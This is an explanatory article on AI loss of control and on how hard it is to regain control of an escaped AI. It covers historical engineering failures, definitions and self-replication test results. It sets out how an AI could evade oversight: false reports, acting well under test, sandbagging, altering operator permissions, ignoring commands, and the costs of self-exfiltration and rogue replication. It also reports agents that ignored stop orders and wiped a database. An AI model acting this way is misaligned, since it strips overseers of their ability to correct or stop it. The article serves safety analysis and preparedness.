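# Regaining control of an AI that has escaped its operators: why it becomes difficult

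## What does it mean for an AI to be out of reach?

In AI safety, "loss of control" means that an AI system keeps running and nobody can steer or stop it, or nobody can without sacrifices people would be unwilling to make. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, complains that nearly all the literature on the subject deals with prevention, meaning how to build systems that behave well and how to keep them under control when they don't. Much less of it deals with how operators might regain control of a system that already acts on its own. Whether they can depends a good deal on what a running AI physically is and who can access it.

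An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a file of weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware, known as compute, can run it. Compute consists mainly of specialised AI chips in data centres. The file does nothing until computers load the weights and feed them input. One file can support many running copies at once, on unconnected machines.

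An agent is a running model connected to tools that let it send emails, run code, move files or spend money. To do any of this on other people's computers, it needs credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to an account or machine.

"Stopping the AI" is therefore an ambiguous phrase. Halting one running copy leaves the file in place, and deleting the file leaves any other copies of it. If a credential is revoked, the model loses the access it gave but keeps running.

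### The levers and who holds them

No single switch can shut down a strong AI system because such systems run across many computers, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026). At least five parties have some control over a running model, but each party's control is limited.

| Holder | Lever | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, who trains the model | Pause it, retrain it, delete the weights | Copies on machines that belong to someone else |
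| Deployer, who puts the model to work | Halt the agent, revoke its credentials, narrow its permissions | Credentials and accounts the agent has obtained elsewhere |
| Cloud host, who rents out the servers | Shut down servers, close the customer's account | Other hosts and private hardware |
| Network operator | Cut the servers' connection to the outside | A copy that can work offline or has another route |
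| Power supplier | Cut the electricity to a building or district | Sites with their own generators |

The deployer can stop an AI selectively. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product that can halt a single request, a session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, and that then blocks the credentials the agent needs. A power supplier has much less precise control, because cutting power to a district to stop the AI servers there also cuts power to the hospital. Chip makers may one day be able to stop an AI too. In 2024, according to Axios, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid authorisation.

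A system is out of reach when none of these levers can affect it in time. Timing matters because a lever that takes a week to use is little help against a system that can copy itself within hours.

Many AIs that behave badly are still well within their operators' reach. In early 2026, Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure AI agents behave, watched her own agent delete her emails in bulk. It kept going despite repeated instructions to stop, but she was still able to shut it down with the digital equivalent of pulling the plug, Fortune (2026) reported.

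An AI can also be out of reach for one party but not for another. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could defend its own machines but could not shut the models down, whereas OpenAI could deactivate the research prototype involved, and did (OpenAI, 2026). If a model instead copied its own weights to a rented server abroad, which researchers call self-exfiltration, the developer would lose control of that copy, but the server's owner could still turn it off.

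There is no real example yet of a system that nobody can stop without causing unacceptable harm. In an imagined case, copies might be running in data centres in a dozen countries, with dormant clones (a possibility Gruetzemacher raises) on scattered devices. Only cutting the network or the power across whole regions would be sure to halt them all, and only for as long as the outage lasted. This could be done, but it would also stop life-support machines and the supply chains that bring food.

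### How the definitions differ

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) found that writers use "loss of control" for everything from a powerful system suddenly breaking out of a laboratory to people gradually becoming dependent on AI.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, sets two conditions. General-purpose AI systems must be operating "outside of anyone's control", and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". A stolen model that thieves run for their own ends does not meet the first condition, because the thieves control it even though its developer no longer does.

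Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) use a different test in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research institute RAND. They consider control lost when human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI and unintended, potentially catastrophic consequences follow. Their definition doesn't mention whether control can be regained.

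Two cases show how these definitions differ. A coding agent recently wiped a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Oversight had failed to constrain it and nobody intended the result, so RAND's wording arguably covers the case. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, think that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers it too, since the code's only test is whether humans can reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They think the International Report's definition does not, because regaining control was simple. The International Report's definition would, however, already cover an escaped copy that runs on a server nobody can find and has so far harmed no one, while RAND's would cover it only once something bad had followed.

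The International Report's definition is better for questions about recovery because it makes the difficulty of recovery a criterion. RAND's definition suits emergency planners, who have to act before anyone knows how hard recovery will be. Waiting to find out could be dangerous. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

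The phrase "extremely costly" is a recent addition. The 2025 edition of the International Report had "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues objected that this left open whether a recovery that was possible but ruinous would count. Under the 2026 wording it does. (*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older phrase.)

Gruetzemacher bases his whole scheme on the distinction between recovery that is extremely costly and recovery that is impossible. If recovery is extremely costly, people can plan how to hold the system where it is, how to remove the threat before reconnecting anything, and how to restore what the shutdown broke. If recovery is impossible, a response plan is pointless, and the useful work is to keep the situation from arising. He thinks some impossible recoveries would become extremely costly ones if there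 were hardware that ran autonomous machines only with human authorisation, or a physical switch that let people quickly shut down a power plant.

The harm a shutdown does also depends on how well prepared the society is. Leaders who expect the harm to be manageable are more likely to order a shutdown, so a country with food reserves and backup power might stop a system that its unprepared neighbour would have to tolerate. During an incident, nobody may know whether regaining control is impossible or only very harmful, and people who wrongly assume it is impossible would give up too early.

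Stix and colleagues have tried to grade the cases in between. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, and could estimate the financial cost of only 12. They then sorted these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it, perhaps with great effort and expense. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction. The threshold between deviation and bounded loss is about $1.4 billion in damage, a figure they took from a US government risk assessment and adjusted for inflation.

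The scheme is more useful for telling a nuisance from a national emergency than for judging whether a system is out of reach. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and for persistence, so the two measures necessarily rise and fall together. This leaves no obvious place for a system that does modest harm but that nobody could ever remove. Gruetzemacher allows for this case, noting that recovery can be impossible without leading to extinction or catastrophe.

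### Adversarial and accidental loss

AI systems can get out of reach without working against anyone. Gruetzemacher calls a loss of control adversarial when an AI intentionally seeks to undermine human control, and accidental when it results from how systems and institutions interact. An accidental loss can happen when agents interact faster than people can follow, or when many agents compete for electricity or market liquidity and use it up before anyone steps in. It can also happen when a society depends on AI for so long that it loses the skills to manage without it, or can't agree to switch it off.

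An adversarial system adapts to attempts to stop it, and may have a second server ready before the first is shut down. Gruetzemacher argues that an accidental runaway stops once someone breaks the coupling, so he wants automatic circuit breakers for accidents and escalating shutdowns for adversaries. That seems right when the problem is speed or coupling, but it seems wrong when the problem is dependence, because people can turn the system off but doing so causes harm.

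The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits its chapter on loss of control to what it calls active loss, which is close to the adversarial kind. Active loss requires AI systems that can undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability, and a deployment that gives them the access and permissions to do so. The propensity does not have to come from the AI, since a person could instruct a system to evade control.

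Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Some find even human extinction plausible, while others argue that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will detect dangerous behaviour first. These are serious objections to scenarios in which an AI deliberately resists control, but they are weaker against accidental loss of control, which requires neither deception nor extraordinary ability.

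Both worries are about as old as the computer. In a 1951 talk Alan Turing supposed that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. (In the novel, Gruetzemacher points out, they never do.)

Turing did not explain how people would lose control of machines. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, offered an explanation in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), an article in *Science*. He rejected the assumption that people can always interfere with a machine they have made. People steer by feedback, which means they see what is happening, act, and then look again. If a machine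 acts too fast for this, its operator may not know when to switch it off until it is too late, even if the off switch works. Similarly, a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if his brakes work. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because no signal reaches him about the position of his limbs.

In another of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier, even though nothing in the factory resists him. Wiener's advice therefore focused on prevention. If people use a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it", he wrote, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want.

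### Control as what people can still do

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control from the human side, again using Wiener's feedback loop. They object that definitions such as RAND's concern people's failure to constrain the AI, and that the literature seldom explains what control is. In their view, being in control means being able to set goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must be attainable but not certain to happen anyway, which is why nobody controls the sunrise.

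Control in this sense has four requirements. People must be able to set goals and change them. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They need enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which cyberneticians call requisite variety. And the parts of the system they rely on must work toward roughly the same goals. It also always matters who is in control and at what level, because a company can lose control of something that the state above it still controls.

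On this account, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. None of the AI systems has escaped, and each would stop if its owner switched it off, but the courts can no longer reliably do their job.

Chin and colleagues' definition is too broad to serve as a test of whether an AI is out of reach. They say that losses of control in their sense have been possible for a long time, whereas an engineer with a runaway agent needs to know whether the off switch works. The definition would also treat an escaped copy that was quietly gathering money as little more than its developer's private failure until the copy interfered with other people. It does help with the phrase "extremely costly", which doesn't specify the kind of cost, by suggesting that we measure cost by what people can no longer do. For example,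 a government that regains control of an AI by blacking out a region loses control over whether the hospitals there run for as long as the blackout lasts.

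## How do operators lose command of a machine that is still running?

Chin and colleagues treat a working loop of four steps as a condition of control. Operators observe the machine, decide what it should do, and send it a command, and the machine obeys. The operators then check what the command did.

Any one of four failures can leave a machine running with nobody in command. Operators who can't observe the machine may misjudge its state and send commands that don't suit it. If they can't decide what to do, or decide too slowly, a working off switch goes unused. A command may fail to arrive because the radio has failed, or it may arrive and have no effect. Engineers have seen all four failures in machines with no aims of their own.

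### Observing: the SOHO spacecraft

In May 2009 an American Predator drone lost its return link, the channel that carries data from the aircraft to the ground. The drone never came back and nobody found a crash site, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009). The crew knew they could no longer monitor it. By contrast, the operators of SOHO, a European and American spacecraft that studied the Sun from about 1.5 million kilometres away, had plenty of data in June 1998 but misread them.

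SOHO had three gyroscopes to measure its roll. Its automatic emergency mode relied on gyro A to control the roll, while gyro B was used to detect excessive rotation. Operators had switched A off to reduce wear, and a revised command sequence omitted the line that let the onboard computer restart it in an emergency. A second error made B's roll readings twenty times too high, which falsely triggered emergency mode at 23:16 Universal Time on 24 June. The operators corrected B but didn't notice that A was off.

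Gyroscopes read slightly wrong even at rest, so SOHO's computer subtracted a known error from each reading. Gyro A was off and read exactly zero, so the subtraction produced a small rotation that didn't exist. Over fifteen minutes this added up to an imaginary roll, and the thrusters fired to cancel it, which made the spacecraft actually roll. Gyro B detected the roll correctly and triggered emergency mode again. The operators saw no rotation on gyro A and some on gyro B. They quickly decided B was faulty and switched it off, which also removed the protection against excessive roll. SOHO spun faster until it could no longer keep its panels toward the Sun. Its telemetry, the stream of measurements a spacecraft sends home, ended at 04:43 on 25 June.

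A joint NASA/ESA (1998) investigation board found nothing wrong with the spacecraft. The operators could have prevented the loss by checking, at any time in those five hours, whether gyro A was spinning. The onboard computer had stored the last telemetry from before each emergency, and the operators' script included a step for examining it. Engineers had designed the emergency mode to hold SOHO safely for at least 48 hours while people worked out what was wrong, but both times the team began recovery almost at once, eager to get back to a crowded schedule. A similar shortcut in March had done no lasting harm, and the board thought this had made the team overconfident.

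The recovery took three months and more than 160 people, according to *SOHO's Recovery* by Vandenbussche. On 23 July, the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico bounced a radar signal off the silent spacecraft and a dish in California received the echo, which confirmed SOHO's position and showed that it was turning about once a minute. The team picked up its radio signal on 3 August and telemetry five days later. The fuel had partly frozen, and thawing the tank took 275 hours of heating from batteries that had to be recharged repeatedly. SOHO returned to normal operation on 25 September with only one of its three gyros working. When that one failed in December, engineers wrote software to fly the spacecraft without gyros.

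The recovery was partly lucky. As SOHO moved round the Sun, its panels slowly came back into the light before mid-November, after which its orbit would have begun to diverge quickly and carried it away for good. But the recovery also depended on engineers being able to find SOHO by radar and solve the equations for its motion, neither of which required a response from the spacecraft.

### Deciding: Knight Capital

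On 1 August 2012, trading software at the American broker Knight Capital malfunctioned. Senior staff could see that something was badly wrong, and the firm could have disconnected the software from the market, but it took them about 45 minutes to stop it. Knight lost more than $460 million.

The software was an order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had put new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on. The old function had counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was full, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never retested the function. So when 212 small customer orders arrived with the old signal attached, the server kept sending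 orders to the market long after exchanges had filled the originals. Those orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, leaving Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of others.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US market regulator, the SEC, reports that before trading opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails naming the defunct function. Knight hadn't set these up as alarms, and people generally didn't read them. After the opening, managers watched an enormous position build up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where each one came from.

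Observation was therefore poor, but I would not put the main break there, and neither, in effect, did the regulator.

Knight's managers had seen enough to act, but they had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so the technology staff looked for the bug while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old function on those as well. SOHO's operators had made much the same mistake when they switched off the one gyro that was reading correctly. Almost all of Knight's losses came from the trades, which remained binding after the router stopped, rather than from the work of regaining command of it.

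### Sending: the Reaper drone

An MQ-9 Reaper is a large armed drone that its crew flies from the ground over a data link. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, a crew lost control of one during a combat mission. The drone was on course to leave Afghan airspace, so a crewed aircraft brought it down in a remote part of northern Afghanistan on 13 September 2009. It hit a mountainside, and the Air Force had no reports of civilian injuries. The announcement does not include how long the drone flew without command.

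Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* adds details from leaked Pentagon documents that the New York Times had reported. The drone was heading for Tajikistan, and repeated attempts to regain control had failed, when an F-15E fighter destroyed its engine with a missile. At the last minute, the drone's controller regained the link and steered the aircraft into a mountain.

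In Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*, an Air Force spokesman explained that commanders ordered the Reaper drone shot down only after exhausting every option for regaining control. They had to act before it crossed the border. The link came back, but by then the drone had no engine and the crew could choose only where it crashed. The Air Force could stop the drone because it knew the drone's location and had a fighter within range, but stopping it meant losing the aircraft.

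### Obeying: Galaxy 15

The satellite Galaxy 15 relayed television to North America from a fixed position above the equator. It stopped responding to its operator, Intelsat, at 09:48 Universal Time on 5 April 2010, according to Intelsat reports cited in *Space Weather Conditions at the Time of the Galaxy 15 Spacecraft Anomaly* (Denig, Green and colleagues, 2010). During April, Intelsat unsuccessfully sent it more than 200,000 commands to switch off its relay equipment or change its course, according to *Space Security 2011* (2011).

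Galaxy 15's relay equipment kept running. Because customers still had their service, Intelsat at first thought the fault "not terribly serious", as The Space Review put it. But the satellite couldn't correct its course, so it drifted out of its slot and past other satellites, rebroadcasting any signal it picked up in its frequency band. *A Summary of the Galaxy 15 Incident* (Weeden, 2011) compares it to an open microphone. Between May and December, other satellites made 15 manoeuvres to limit the interference. Even so, on 6 December Galaxy 15 briefly interrupted a feed of satellite data to the US National Weather Service.

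By then the satellite's solar panels no longer faced the Sun. On 23 December its battery ran flat, its command unit reset, and it began accepting commands again after almost nine months. Intelsat said the unit was designed to reset after a complete loss of power, according to Satellite Today's *Intelsat Restores Power to Galaxy 15; Recovery Efforts Underway* (2010). The company suspected that the built-in software for handling commands and telemetry was at fault, and Weeden identifies a static discharge as the underlying cause.

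Intelsat put its operating costs from the incident at under $1 million, plus thousands of hours of staff time, according to Next TV's *Intelsat Regains Control Of Galaxy 15 'Zombie' Satellite*. That figure excludes lost value, and Intelsat wrote down $110.6 million in 2010 for Galaxy 15 and another damaged satellite together. The outcome was still mild for so long a loss of command, because Intelsat had a spare satellite in orbit to take over the customers, competitors cooperated, and everyone could calculate where Galaxy 15 would be a week later. By mid-February 2011, Galaxy 15 was back in operation as a spare.

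### What a machine does when commands stop

Galaxy 15 had, in effect, a very slow dead man's switch. The usual example is on a train, where the driver has to keep pressing a pedal or holding a handle. If he collapses and lets go, the brakes come on without anyone having to notice the emergency or send a stop command. Many computers have a similar device, a watchdog timer, which restarts the machine unless its program regularly resets the timer. Space engineers use command-loss timers, which make a probe try its backup equipment if it has received nothing from Earth for a set period.

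Stopping by default suits a train because a stationary train is usually safe, but an aircraft that stops its engine in flight will come down. Drone crews therefore load a pre-set route, which the Air Force calls an emergency mission, for the aircraft to follow if it loses its link. A U.S. Department of Defense report on a Reaper lost in 2017 describes the crew updating the start of that route as part of their standard checklists. SOHO's emergency mode was similar: the spacecraft was to turn toward the Sun, where it would have power and warmth, and wait while people worked out what to do.

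Fallbacks fail when the original fault also damages the systems they rely on. The U.S. Air Force found that a 2015 fire in a Predator's engine compartment damaged the drone's data link and flight controls and led to engine failure, so the drone could not fly its lost-link route. The SOHO spacecraft's fallback needed a gyro that its operators had switched off. In 2017, another Predator lost its link while flying normally at 13,000 feet. According to the U.S. Air Force, neither radar controllers nor a fighter in the area could detect it with certainty near its emergency route, and investigators never found the wreckage.

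For trading software, the safe default is generally to stop. A US rule adopted in 2010 already required brokers to have controls that block orders once the firm exceeds preset financial limits. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups, the SEC noted, but it had never connected anything similar to the router.

An ordinary program on a rented server keeps running by default, even if its owner closes their laptop or loses their internet connection. With Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers, the customer sets how many copies of a program should run. Kubernetes then restarts copies that crash and replaces those on failed machines. If someone kills one copy, another may start within seconds, so stopping them all requires changing that number. Some cloud services limit how long each task can run, but spending alerts usually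 just warn the customer without stopping the program.

Servers restart crashed programs by default for good commercial reasons. A shop wants its website to survive a crash at three in the morning, and most crashes are harmless faults that a restart will fix. For most programs, an unwanted stop does more harm than an unwanted hour of running. An AI agent on the same servers is also restarted by default, but if it is misbehaving, the extra hour of running may well do more harm than the stop.

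### When the system itself breaks a link

Safety engineers can look for such failures in advance with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It is based on the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which treats accidents as failures of control that can happen even when every component works as intended. Analysts diagram the control loop and look for commands that could be unsafe because they are missing, unnecessary, badly timed or of the wrong duration. Knight, for example, disconnected too late, and SOHO's operators gave a command they should never have given and ended a safe mode too soon.

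In their December 2025 paper, Barrett and colleagues apply the method to a loop in which people supervise a system that contains an AI. They found that the AI can affect how every other part of the loop works, even though it sits at only one point. This is the main difference from the engineering cases. Galaxy 15 failed to execute 200,000 commands, but it didn't learn from them. A capable AI system could respond to its operators' recovery attempts by breaking another link.

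An AI could start by sending false reports to keep its operators from seeing what it was doing. It might also behave well whenever it recognised a test, or deliberately underperform, so that its operators built safeguards for a weaker system than the one they had. On the SOHO spacecraft, an inactive gyro happened to read zero, which reassured the operators, and they dismissed the gyro that was working correctly. An AI that knew which reading its operators checked could falsify it deliberately, and they might then make the same mistake.

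Barrett and colleagues argue that if an AI acts faster than people can react, operators have to base their decisions on predictions of what it will do, and their predictions of a complex system are likely to be poor. Even when the AI hasn't deceived them and they know they should shut it down, operators may refuse because their business depends on it.

A system normally checks that a command comes from someone entitled to give it. Barrett and colleagues suggest that an AI could manipulate this check so that its real operator appears to be an impostor. An agent with administrator rights might find it easier to change the permissions so that the operator's account can no longer stop it.

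Finally, an AI may receive a valid command and disregard it. In one of the paper's scenarios, the AI has goals of its own and obeys only commands that don't interfere with them. In another, it shares its designers' goals but judges that obeying would put the system in a dangerous state. Even if that judgment were right, the operators would still have lost command of the AI, and they might struggle to tell which of the two cases they were facing.

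The paper's worked example suggests a partial defence. An imaginary intelligence agency uses an AI agent to flag bomb plots in chat messages. The agent's supervisors check samples of what it flagged and what it passed over, and compare its flags with threats they learn about from other sources. The comparison helps because the agent doesn't control those sources, just as Arecibo's radar didn't depend on anything SOHO transmitted. For an AI on known servers, separate equipment could provide a similar check by measuring electricity use or network traffic, though this would show only that the AI was active, not what it was trying to do.

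Barrett and colleagues list possible failures but don't estimate how often any of them would happen. Their analysis covers one simple loop during normal operation and leaves out groups of AI agents and systems that modify themselves. They say it is an open question whether the method would work for AI much more capable than people. They see some hope in the example of a chief executive, who uses layers of management to control an organisation that is collectively far more capable than any one person. But they concede that an AI might differ from such an organisation in its speed and in how far it could scale up deception.

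A dead man's switch can help against an AI that ignores commands if the AI needs something only its operators can renew, such as a permission that expires. The AI must also have no control over the timer. A train driver can defeat a simple dead man's pedal by resting a weight on it, and an AI that could generate its own "all is well" signal could similarly defeat the switch.

The loop also depends on operators knowing which machine they are commanding. Suppose an agent has copied its weights to a server rented under another name. The operators notice something odd and order the original to stop. It stops, and their screens correctly show that it has. Observation, decision, command and obedience have all worked, but the copy is still running on a server that their commands can't reach.

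## What would an escaped AI need to keep running, and could it get it?

To last for months outside its developer's hardware, an AI system would need a copy of its weights and enough compute to run them. It would need money to rent servers, unless it stole the compute, and accounts with banks and cloud companies, many of which check who their customers are. It would also need regular upkeep: restarting what crashes, renewing what expires, and moving elsewhere when a host shuts it down.

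How scarce these things are depends mostly on the model. Developers of closed models guard the weights, but anyone can download the weights of an open model for free. Almost any computer can run a very small model, but a large one needs AI chips in closely linked groups, and far fewer companies rent those out. An identity is hard for any AI to get, because none has a passport. Upkeep is cheap, but one missed payment or botched restart can end the copy.

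An escaped AI might not even need its own weights. It could pass its goals, notes and procedures to a weaker model that anyone can download, which could continue its work less capably. *AI shutdown stops being a reliable universal control by roughly 2027–2032* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) includes this idea in a threat assessment written by Anthropic's model Claude, so it is a possibility to consider rather than evidence. The people trying to stop the AI would face much the same problem whether or not the successor counted as the same AI.

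### What a copy costs to run

A model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits, if each parameter is stored in one byte. A connection that carries one gigabit a second would send the file in about 2.2 hours.

To run the model at a useful speed, the chips have to hold the whole file in their own fast memory. The H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, has 80 gigabytes, so sixteen of them hold 1,280 gigabytes, enough for the weights and some working space. Running sixteen chips all day uses 384 chip-hours, which cost about $770 to $1,150 at $2 to $3 each. Prices in mid-October 2026 were near the top of that range or above it. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. At $2.74, the chips cost $1,052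 a day, or about $384,000 a year.

The copy therefore has to earn about $44 an hour around the clock to keep running. One loaded model can work on many tasks at once, which makes this easier. If thirty agents shared the same sixteen chips, each would need to earn roughly $1.50 an hour.

To multiply, the copy must also save enough to set up a second one. Suppose a new copy needs a week's rent, $7,365, before it earns anything. If S is this start-up cost, r the copy's daily income and c its daily rent, the first copy can pay for a second after S / (r − c) days. A copy that takes in $2,000 a day can afford a second in about eight days. A copy that takes in $1,100 a day needs about five months, and could never save enough if the price of a chip-hour rose by thirteen cents. The number of copies would keep doubling at the same pace as long as each new copy earned as much as the first, but customers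 and rentable chips would run out at some point.

If the price of a chip-hour stays the same, the rent rises in proportion to the size of the file:

| Model | File | Time to send at 1 gigabit per second | 80-gigabyte chips | Rent per day at $2.74 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, half a byte each | 0.5 TB | 1.1 hours | 8 | $526 |
| 1 trillion parameters, one byte each | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 16 | $1,052 |
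| 5 trillion parameters, one byte each | 5 TB | 11 hours | 80 | $5,261 |

Storing each parameter in half a byte halves the bill but makes the model somewhat less accurate. The practical difficulty probably grows faster than the rent as the number of chips rises. Eighty chips fill ten standard eight-chip servers, which need very fast links because the chips constantly exchange data while the model runs. Many companies will rent one such server to a stranger, but an order for ten linked servers is much more conspicuous.

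At the other end of the scale, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*) ran a model with 27 billion parameters on a single chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. An escaped copy of such a model could keep running on very little money, but it would be less able to earn money, hide or repair itself than a model forty times its size.

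### METR's threat model

In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published what it called the rogue replication threat model. As Air and colleagues summarise it, METR defined agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. (METR's more recent work includes METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on agents inside AI companies.)

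The idea has since appeared in guidance for ordinary businesses. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, describes a self-sustaining population of agents that keeps running without anyone's authorisation after its original task ends. A business can limit how many agents it runs and how much they spend, or choose a model too weak to replicate. But according to the framework, judging which models are too weak is a job for the leading AI developers and safety researchers.

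If such a population runs on rented chips, its total income limits its size. At October's price for completed rentals, a billion dollars a year would rent about 41,700 chips, enough to run some 2,600 copies of the trillion-parameter model in the example. If the agents steal their compute, income no longer sets that limit, and the population's size depends more on how many machines they can break into.

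AI companies at first treated autonomous replication as a reason to hold a model back. Anthropic and OpenAI have since loosened their rules on it, even as models have become much better at replicating. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards, originally listed replication as one of the triggers. According to Air and colleagues, the 2024 version reduced it to a "checkpoint" that did not require the stronger safeguards, and the 2026 version dropped it from that set of thresholds. OpenAI likewise moved replication to a research category that no longer delays releases.

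### What the tests have found

The main early measurements come from RepliBench, a set of 20 tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Each covers a skill that a self-replicating AI would need, such as passing the "know your customer" checks that financial services require or buying compute from a cloud provider. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) tracks 11 of the tests over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

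Models did best at the early stages, obtaining compute and money. They struggled to set themselves up on the new compute and to keep their access to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows a similar pattern for two older models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which did well at obtaining compute but had mixed results on the rest.

An escaped system would have to complete the tasks in sequence, so a 60% success rate on separate tasks overstates its chance of completing them all. If it needed four steps and had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. An agent can often retry a failed step, but outside a laboratory a failed attempt may alert somebody. The Institute concluded that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

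*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tested whether agents could save themselves when told that they faced termination. To succeed, an agent had to create a new deployment and move there, because adding copies to its existing deployment would not save it. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct copied itself in 80% of runs and Mistral's small model did so in all of them, but neither ever moved to a new deployment. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash-preview moved in 20% of runs and made more than three copies of itself in 80%.

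The test by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research was the first in which a model completed every step, from breaking into a server to getting a new copy running there. They put an agent on one server and told it to break into a second, which they had built with a single, easily exploited flaw and no defences. The agent then had to install a working model there, along with the software that lets a model act as an agent. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

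Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model, refused in 77 of 124 runs. In the other 47, it took full control of the target 30 times. It then had to start a second agent to do the copying, which it managed 15 times. Twelve of those agents found the model's files, and nine made working copies, a success rate of 19% across the 47 runs. Of the 38 failures, 21 came after the model had taken control of the target.

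Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 usually failed at a different step. It took control of the target in all 37 runs it attempted and copied the weights in 32, but only six copies ended up answering requests. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs (81%), up from 6% for the original Opus 4 nine months earlier, in May 2025. The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen's. These figures therefore do not show that Claude can copy itself out of Anthropic.

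Getting a model running on an unfamiliar machine is ordinary technical work. Air and colleagues attribute most of the later failures to transfers timing out or agents reaching the limit on how much text they could handle, rather than to a lack of ability. If that is right, better supporting software could prevent many of these failures. The break-ins were probably easier than they would be in practice, because real servers have firewalls and intrusion alarms, and the necessary passwords are seldom stored where a web application can reach them.

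The copies could also copy themselves. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented server in Canada and spread to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single instruction and with no human help. The researchers stopped it there. However, they had chosen all the targets and told the agent where to look. In the tests with the larger Qwen model, success fell from 19% on the first step to 9% on the second and 6% on the third, each against a different target. At 6%, a copy would need about seventeen attempts on average to make one new copy, so it would need many targets.

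Few internet-facing servers have suitable AI chips, and Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck to replication in the wild is probably finding servers with such chips that are both reachable and vulnerable. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) looked at whether a replicator could avoid this bottleneck by using much weaker hardware. In tests at Anthropic, a 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The concern is cheap household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android television boxes.

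Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The more capable Chinese model GLM-5.2, and others at least as strong, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and replicators could be possible soon after. A population of replicators might take days to double, which is slow for malware, but shutting off any single data centre or account would not stop it.

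Other reviews of the evidence are more cautious, partly because they cover older models. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) classed autonomous replication as "speculative" in October because the two studies it assessed had conflicting results. It covered only systems available up to mid-2025, before most of the rise that Air and colleagues measured. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a hypothetical escaped agent to help people who might have to detect one. It assumes abilities that real agents did not yet have, and cites the UK institute's 2025 results as evidence that they lacked them.

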